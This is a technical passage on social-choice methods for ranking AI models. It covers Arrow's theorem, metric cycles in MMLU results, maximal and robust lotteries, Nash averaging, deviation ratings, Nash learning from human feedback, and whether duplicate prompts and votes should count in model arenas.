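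## Ratings built to ignore duplicates, and what they give up

More votes reduce noise, but they can't stop duplicates from changing a ranking from a misspecified model. The weighted Bradley-Terry fit and harmonic weighting reduce this effect in some cases. Other researchers have looked for rules whose rankings don't change at all when exact copies are added. A theorem from 1950 sets some of the limits on what such rules can achieve.

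### What Arrow's theorem rules out

Kenneth Arrow proved that, with at least three items and at least two voters, no rule for combining rankings can meet all of these conditions:

- The rule works for every possible combination of the voters' rankings.
- It always produces a ranking of all the items, possibly with ties, and never a cycle.
- If every voter ranks x above y, so does the rule.
- The order of x and y depends only on how each voter orders x and y. (This is Arrow's version of IIA.)
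- No voter is a dictator, someone whose strict preferences the rule always follows regardless of what the others want.

The theorem assumes that each voter supplies a complete ranking and that the rule must handle every possible combination of rankings. In *Beyond Arrow*, Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026) treat a benchmark's metrics as the voters. They note that the theorem doesn't strictly apply, because a real benchmark produces only some of those combinations.

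It doesn't strictly apply to an arena either, since a voter there usually judges a single pair. But a shorter argument gives much the same result if the rule uses only win rates and treats all items alike. Suppose x beats y, y beats z and z beats x, each 70% of the time. Under IIA, the order of each pair can depend only on that pair's win rate. If 70% is enough to put the winner ahead, x ranks above y, y above z and z above x, which no ranking allows. So 70% has to count as a tie. The same argument applies to every other percentage, even 100%, because different people may vote on each pair and their votes can still form a cycle.

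If the votes come from a fair sample of people with complete rankings, no such cycle can exceed 67%. That doesn't help much, because a 60% win still has to count as a tie. If x beats y 60% of the time and y beats z 60% of the time, all three items tie, even if everyone prefers x to z.

### Ways around the theorem

The simplest way out is to accept cycles. Pairwise majority puts x above y if more voters prefer x, so a third item can never reverse their order. In the earlier example where A beats both B and C 55% of the time, A stays first. But a new item can create a cycle, which leaves no ranking at all. Gordienko and colleagues give an example from the formal logic questions in MMLU:

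| | Accuracy | Time (seconds) | Answer length (bytes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.65 | 0.49 | 1.17 |
| Qwen1.5 | 0.49 | 0.32 | 2.00 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.40 | 0.41 | 1.00 |

Faster and shorter answers count as better. GPT-4 beats Qwen1.5 on two of the three metrics, Qwen1.5 beats GPT-3.5 on two, and GPT-3.5 beats GPT-4 on two. Gordienko and colleagues found such cycles in 51 of the 57 MMLU subjects. Averaging the ranks avoids cycles but allows rank reversals, which they found in 44 subjects. In one of these, adding Llama 2, which was less accurate than all 15 models already on the list, moved Claude 3 Opus from third place to below Qwen1.5 and GPT-3.5.

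Another solution is to average scores on a fixed scale, as HELM Capabilities does, which uses more information than rankings contain. But the scores need comparable units. GPT-4 is 16 percentage points more accurate than Qwen1.5 and takes 0.17 seconds longer, so someone has to decide how much accuracy a tenth of a second is worth. If length is ignored, GPT-4 ranks higher only if that value is less than about nine points.

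Structure in the voters' rankings can also make cycles impossible. The best-known case is single-peaked preferences, where the items fit on a line so that each voter has a favourite and likes the others less the further they lie from it on either side. Duncan Black showed in 1948 that pairwise majority then never produces a cycle if the number of voters is odd. In one example, the voters are three metrics for the MMLU questions on human aging. One version of GPT-4 is the most accurate, GPT-3.5 is the fastest, and another version of GPT-4 gives the shortest answers. The metrics' rankings are single-peaked with the second version of GPT-4 in the middle, and it beats each of the other models by two metrics to one.

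Gordienko and colleagues tested how often such structure occurs, using 83 sets of models and three to six metrics at a time. Pairwise majority gave a consistent ranking in 94% of cases, compared with 67% for random rankings. The result depended heavily on the metrics. With three measures of accuracy there were no cycles, but with one of accuracy and two of efficiency, only 81% of the rankings were consistent. Most of the model sets were small, and the helpful structures became rarer in larger ones. On OpenML, a different collection of 80 datasets, only half gave a consistent ranking, although one model still beat all the others on another 21.

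### A lottery instead of a ranking

A rule can also return probabilities. Write $M_{ij}$ for the margin of item i over item j, the chance that i beats j minus the chance that j beats i. A maximal lottery gives each item a probability $p_i$ such that

$$\sum_i p_i M_{ij} \ge 0 \quad \text{for every item } j.$$

An item drawn from the lottery wins at least half the time against any fixed opponent. The lottery also solves a game in which two players each secretly pick an item, a random voter compares the two, and the loser gives the winner a point. In this zero-sum game, a player who draws from the maximal lottery can't lose on average. When both players do so, neither can gain by changing, which makes it a Nash equilibrium. Germain Kreweras described these lotteries in 1965, and Peter Fishburn studied them in more detail in 1984, according to *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice* (2015).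 A computer can find one quickly by linear programming.

If one item beats every other, it gets all the probability. In a cycle, several items share it. The simplest case is rock-paper-scissors, where each item always beats one of the others and always loses to the other. Here is what happens when a second pair of scissors joins:

| | Average win rate before | Average win rate after | Lottery before | Lottery after |
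|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | 50% | 67% | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Paper | 50% | 33% | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Scissors | 50% | 50% | 1/3 | 1/6 |
| Second scissors | | 50% | | 1/6 |

Rock now has the highest average win rate and paper the lowest, so a Bradley-Terry ranking puts rock first and paper last. The lottery only splits the scissors' one-third probability between the two copies.

The same thing happens with the three groups of annotators in the proof about reward models, where adding a copy of c moves b ahead of a in the Bradley-Terry fit. The maximal lottery gives a and c 42% each and b 15%, and adding the copy doesn't change the shares of a and b.

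Adding an inferior version of an item doesn't change the other items' shares either. *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (Khalaf, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proves this for cases where the added item does no better than the original against any opponent. In the history question example, the flawed answer z is such a version of y. Adding z put y ahead of x in the reward model, but x beats both with 55%, so the lottery chooses x with or without z.

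Unlike an exact copy, a near-copy can change the lottery however close it is to the original, as Halpern and colleagues note. Suppose A beats B 50.1% of the time, which gives A all the probability. If we add a near-copy of B that ties with B and beats A 50.1% of the time, A's probability drops to zero.

The definition of a copy also depends only on win rates, so two answers with identical win rates count as copies even if different people like them. *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice Revisited* (2026) points out that items with the same margins need not be clones in the voters' rankings.

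Ignoring copies is also a much weaker property than keeping the ranking stable when any new item joins. Suppose *a* beats *b* 60% of the time, so the lottery gives *a* all the probability when only those two compete. Then *c* joins, which beats *a* 80% of the time and loses to *b* 55% of the time. The probabilities become 67% for *b*, 22% for *c* and 11% for *a*. Ranked by probability, *b* is now above *a*, although most voters still prefer *a* to *b*. In a cycle of three, each item's probability is proportional to the margin between the other two, which is hard to explain to a developer whose model has dropped in the ranking.

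### From lotteries to ratings

A lottery gives most items a probability of zero, so it doesn't rank them against each other. In *Re-evaluating Evaluation* (2018), Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues proposed Nash averaging, which rates every item. It uses log-odds instead of margins, finds the equilibrium of the resulting game, and rates each item by its average log-odds against opponents drawn from that equilibrium. If there are several equilibria, it uses the one that spreads the probability most evenly. In their version of the rock-paper-scissors example, every item gets a rating of zero, with or without the copy.

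Every item with a positive probability gets a rating of exactly zero, the highest possible, so ties for first place are common by design. Balduzzi and colleagues applied a version of the method to 20 players on 54 Atari games, with one side choosing players and the other choosing the games that were hardest for them. Humans tied for first with the best AI agents of the time. Plain averages had put some agents ahead of humans, which they attributed to a selection of games that suited the agents.

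The Atari scores had no common unit, so Balduzzi and colleagues subtracted the lowest score on each game and divided by the highest. Adding a copy of an agent doesn't change the scaled scores, but adding an agent with a record score does, as in min-max scaling.

Nash averaging also has a problem that Bradley-Terry doesn't. When one item beats all the others, it is the only opponent that counts. Suppose A beats B 55% of the time, and a new model Z then beats A 70% of the time and B 65%. On the Elo scale:

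| | A | B | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nash average without Z | 0 | −35 | |
| Nash average with Z | −147 | −108 | 0 |
| Average win rate with Z | 42.5% | 40% | 67.5% |

B now overtakes A because only their results against Z matter, while the Bradley-Terry ranking keeps A ahead. The AHP's ideal mode can reverse rankings in a similar way when an item sets a new best score, and new best models appear often on AI leaderboards.

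### Tests on language models

An arena can contain duplicate prompts as well as duplicate models. *Re-evaluating Open-Ended Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Liu, Gemp and colleagues, 2025) therefore adds a third player to the game. Two players choose models, and the third chooses a prompt and scores higher when the prompt clearly separates the two models. A model's rating is the average gain or loss a player would get by switching to that model at the equilibrium.

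They tested this on 17 models and 500 prompts, with Gemini 1.5 Pro as the judge. At first the ratings put the models in nearly the same order as Elo, with a few moving one or two places. They then added up to 500 copies of prompts on which Gemini 1.5 Pro, which had been in first place, did badly. With 250 copies, it fell well down the Elo ranking but stayed first in the equilibrium ratings. Because Gemini 1.5 Pro was also the judge, Liu and colleagues warn against reading the results as an objective assessment of the models.

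A three-player game can have many equilibria that imply different ratings, and Liu and colleagues compared theirs with 128 others. The usual method, choosing the most even equilibrium, fails here because which one is most even depends on the number of copies. They instead used a measure of evenness that counts similar choices as one. The guarantee covers only exact copies, though they report that near-copies changed the rankings gradually.

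*Deviation Ratings* (Marris, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses a broader class of equilibria, in which the players may coordinate their choices. The method looks for an equilibrium that makes the largest gain from switching to any model or task as small as possible, fixes the ratings this determines, and repeats the step for the rest. Several equilibria may remain, but they all give the same ratings, so the method doesn't need to choose one. The paper proves that these ratings always exist and that exact copies never change them.

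On LiveBench, a benchmark with 18 tasks, deviation ratings put GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3.1 405B and Gemini 1.5 Pro in joint first place. Each was strong on a different task, such as Claude on code generation and Gemini on summarising. Marris and colleagues consider the tie correct, because any order among models with different strengths depends on how much each task matters. The tie is a fair description of the evidence, but someone who has to choose one model still needs to decide how to weight the tasks.

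These methods also need more data than an arena collects. Liu and colleagues had the judge compare every pair of models on every prompt eight times, for a total of 544,000 judgements for 17 models. Arena users compare only two models on each prompt, which is why Marris and colleagues chose LiveBench.

Maximal lotteries need only win rates, so Khalaf and colleagues could calculate one from LMArena's votes. It gave all the probability to Gemini 2.5 Pro. The result is easy to read, but it leaves every other model tied at zero.

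### Small changes with large effects

Khalaf and colleagues also show how suddenly a lottery can change. In their example, English speakers prefer model 1 to models 2 and 3, and model 2 to model 3, each time by 80% to 20%. Spanish speakers agree except that 80% of them prefer model 3 to model 1. The result depends on the share of English speakers:

| English speakers | Model 1 beats model 3 | Lottery for models 1, 2 and 3 | Average win rates |
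|---|---|---|---|
| 49% | 49.4% | 49.5%, 1%, 49.5% | 65%, 50%, 35% |
| 51% | 50.6% | 100%, 0%, 0% | 65%, 50%, 35% |

A shift of two percentage points in the audience takes half of the probability away from model 3, while average win rates hardly change. Nash averaging changes just as abruptly. With 49% English speakers, all three models tie at zero. With 51%, model 3 is 4 Elo points behind model 1, and model 2 is 241 points behind. Model 3 therefore ranks far above model 2, although 80% of each group prefers model 2 and none of model 2's own results has changed.

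Balduzzi and colleagues acknowledge such jumps but argue that the old mix remains almost unbeatable after a small change in the data. This is enough for someone who wants a good mix of models, but not for someone who reads the ratings as a ranking.

Khalaf and colleagues propose "robust lotteries", which maximise the worst-case win rate across a range of possible audiences. These lotteries produce a shortlist of models rather than a ranking. When the researchers divided LMArena's voters by language and let the audience vary freely, the shortlist grew from Gemini 2.5 Pro alone to include DeepSeek R1, Llama 4 Maverick and Claude Opus 4. Widening the range of audiences raised the win rate in the worst-served groups and lowered it modestly in the best-served ones.

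### Nash learning from human feedback

A lottery fits more naturally in training, because a language model already produces its answers at random. In Nash learning from human feedback, Munos and colleagues replace the reward model with the preference model described earlier, which judges two responses at a time. They train the language model to write responses that people would prefer, on average, to those of any other model. In practice, they compare its responses with those from a blend of its current and original versions, and use the predicted preference as the reward.

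*Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) explains that Nash learning implements a maximal lottery if there is no penalty for moving away from the original model. Developers normally use such a penalty, and the result then also depends on what the original model tended to write.

Munos and colleagues give an example in which Nash learning responds less abruptly than reward learning to a small change in the population. Three types of people judge three responses. Each type has a firm opinion about one pair and chooses at random in the other two, and the firm opinions form a cycle. If the types make up 32%, 34% and 34% of the population, reward learning without a penalty produces only the first response. If the first type becomes slightly more common than the other two, it produces only the second. Nash learning gives the three responses shares of 34%, 34% and 32% in the first case and similar shares in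 the second.

But Nash learning doesn't generally share the output in proportion to people's preferences. In the history question, 55% of people prefer the short answer to either long one, so without a penalty Nash learning produces only the short answer, and the other 45% never get what they want.

A theoretical result from Halpern and colleagues also compares reward learning and Nash learning by how satisfied people are on average. It assumes that each annotator makes one comparison and chooses according to the Bradley-Terry formula with their own rewards. Let $\eta$ measure how closely their choices follow those rewards. When $\eta$ is large, the best possible average satisfaction can be about $\eta$ times what reward learning achieves, or even more. It is at most about $\eta/2$ times what Nash learning achieves, and no other method that sees only these comparisons can guarantee a smaller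 factor. These are worst cases, so they don't show which method would do better with typical annotators.

### Should duplicate voters count?

A rule can ignore a copied model without losing any information about what people want, but repeated prompts and votes show how common each request and preference is. Suppose 90 users ask the same coding question and prefer model A's answer, while 10 ask for the same poem and prefer model B's. A rating that ignores duplicate prompts would be the same if 10 users had asked the coding question and 90 had asked for the poem.

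In an election, ten people who agree get ten votes. Maximal lotteries also count every vote when calculating win rates, though they ignore copies of items. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that ignoring duplicate votes goes against the spirit of social choice theory. They argue that an arena still needs protection from duplicate votes as well as duplicate items, because anyone can submit the same prompt many times. Marris and colleagues add that the people who submit prompts may not represent everyone who uses language models.

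These are good reasons to distrust the raw mix of prompts, but neither shows that repetition is meaningless. If one person submits a prompt 500 times to harm a rival, those votes should not count 500 times, but they should if 500 people have the same question. The prompts look identical either way, so a rule based only on the prompts can't distinguish the two cases. An arena could instead limit how often each person votes, and weight topics by how often people need them to correct for an unrepresentative audience.

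Robust lotteries make this choice explicit through a setting for how far the mix of groups may differ from the observed one. At zero, every vote counts as usual. At the maximum, group size no longer matters, so a language with a few hundred voters can affect the result as much as English. This protects small groups, but the lottery may then give probability to a model that most voters rank below the favourite.
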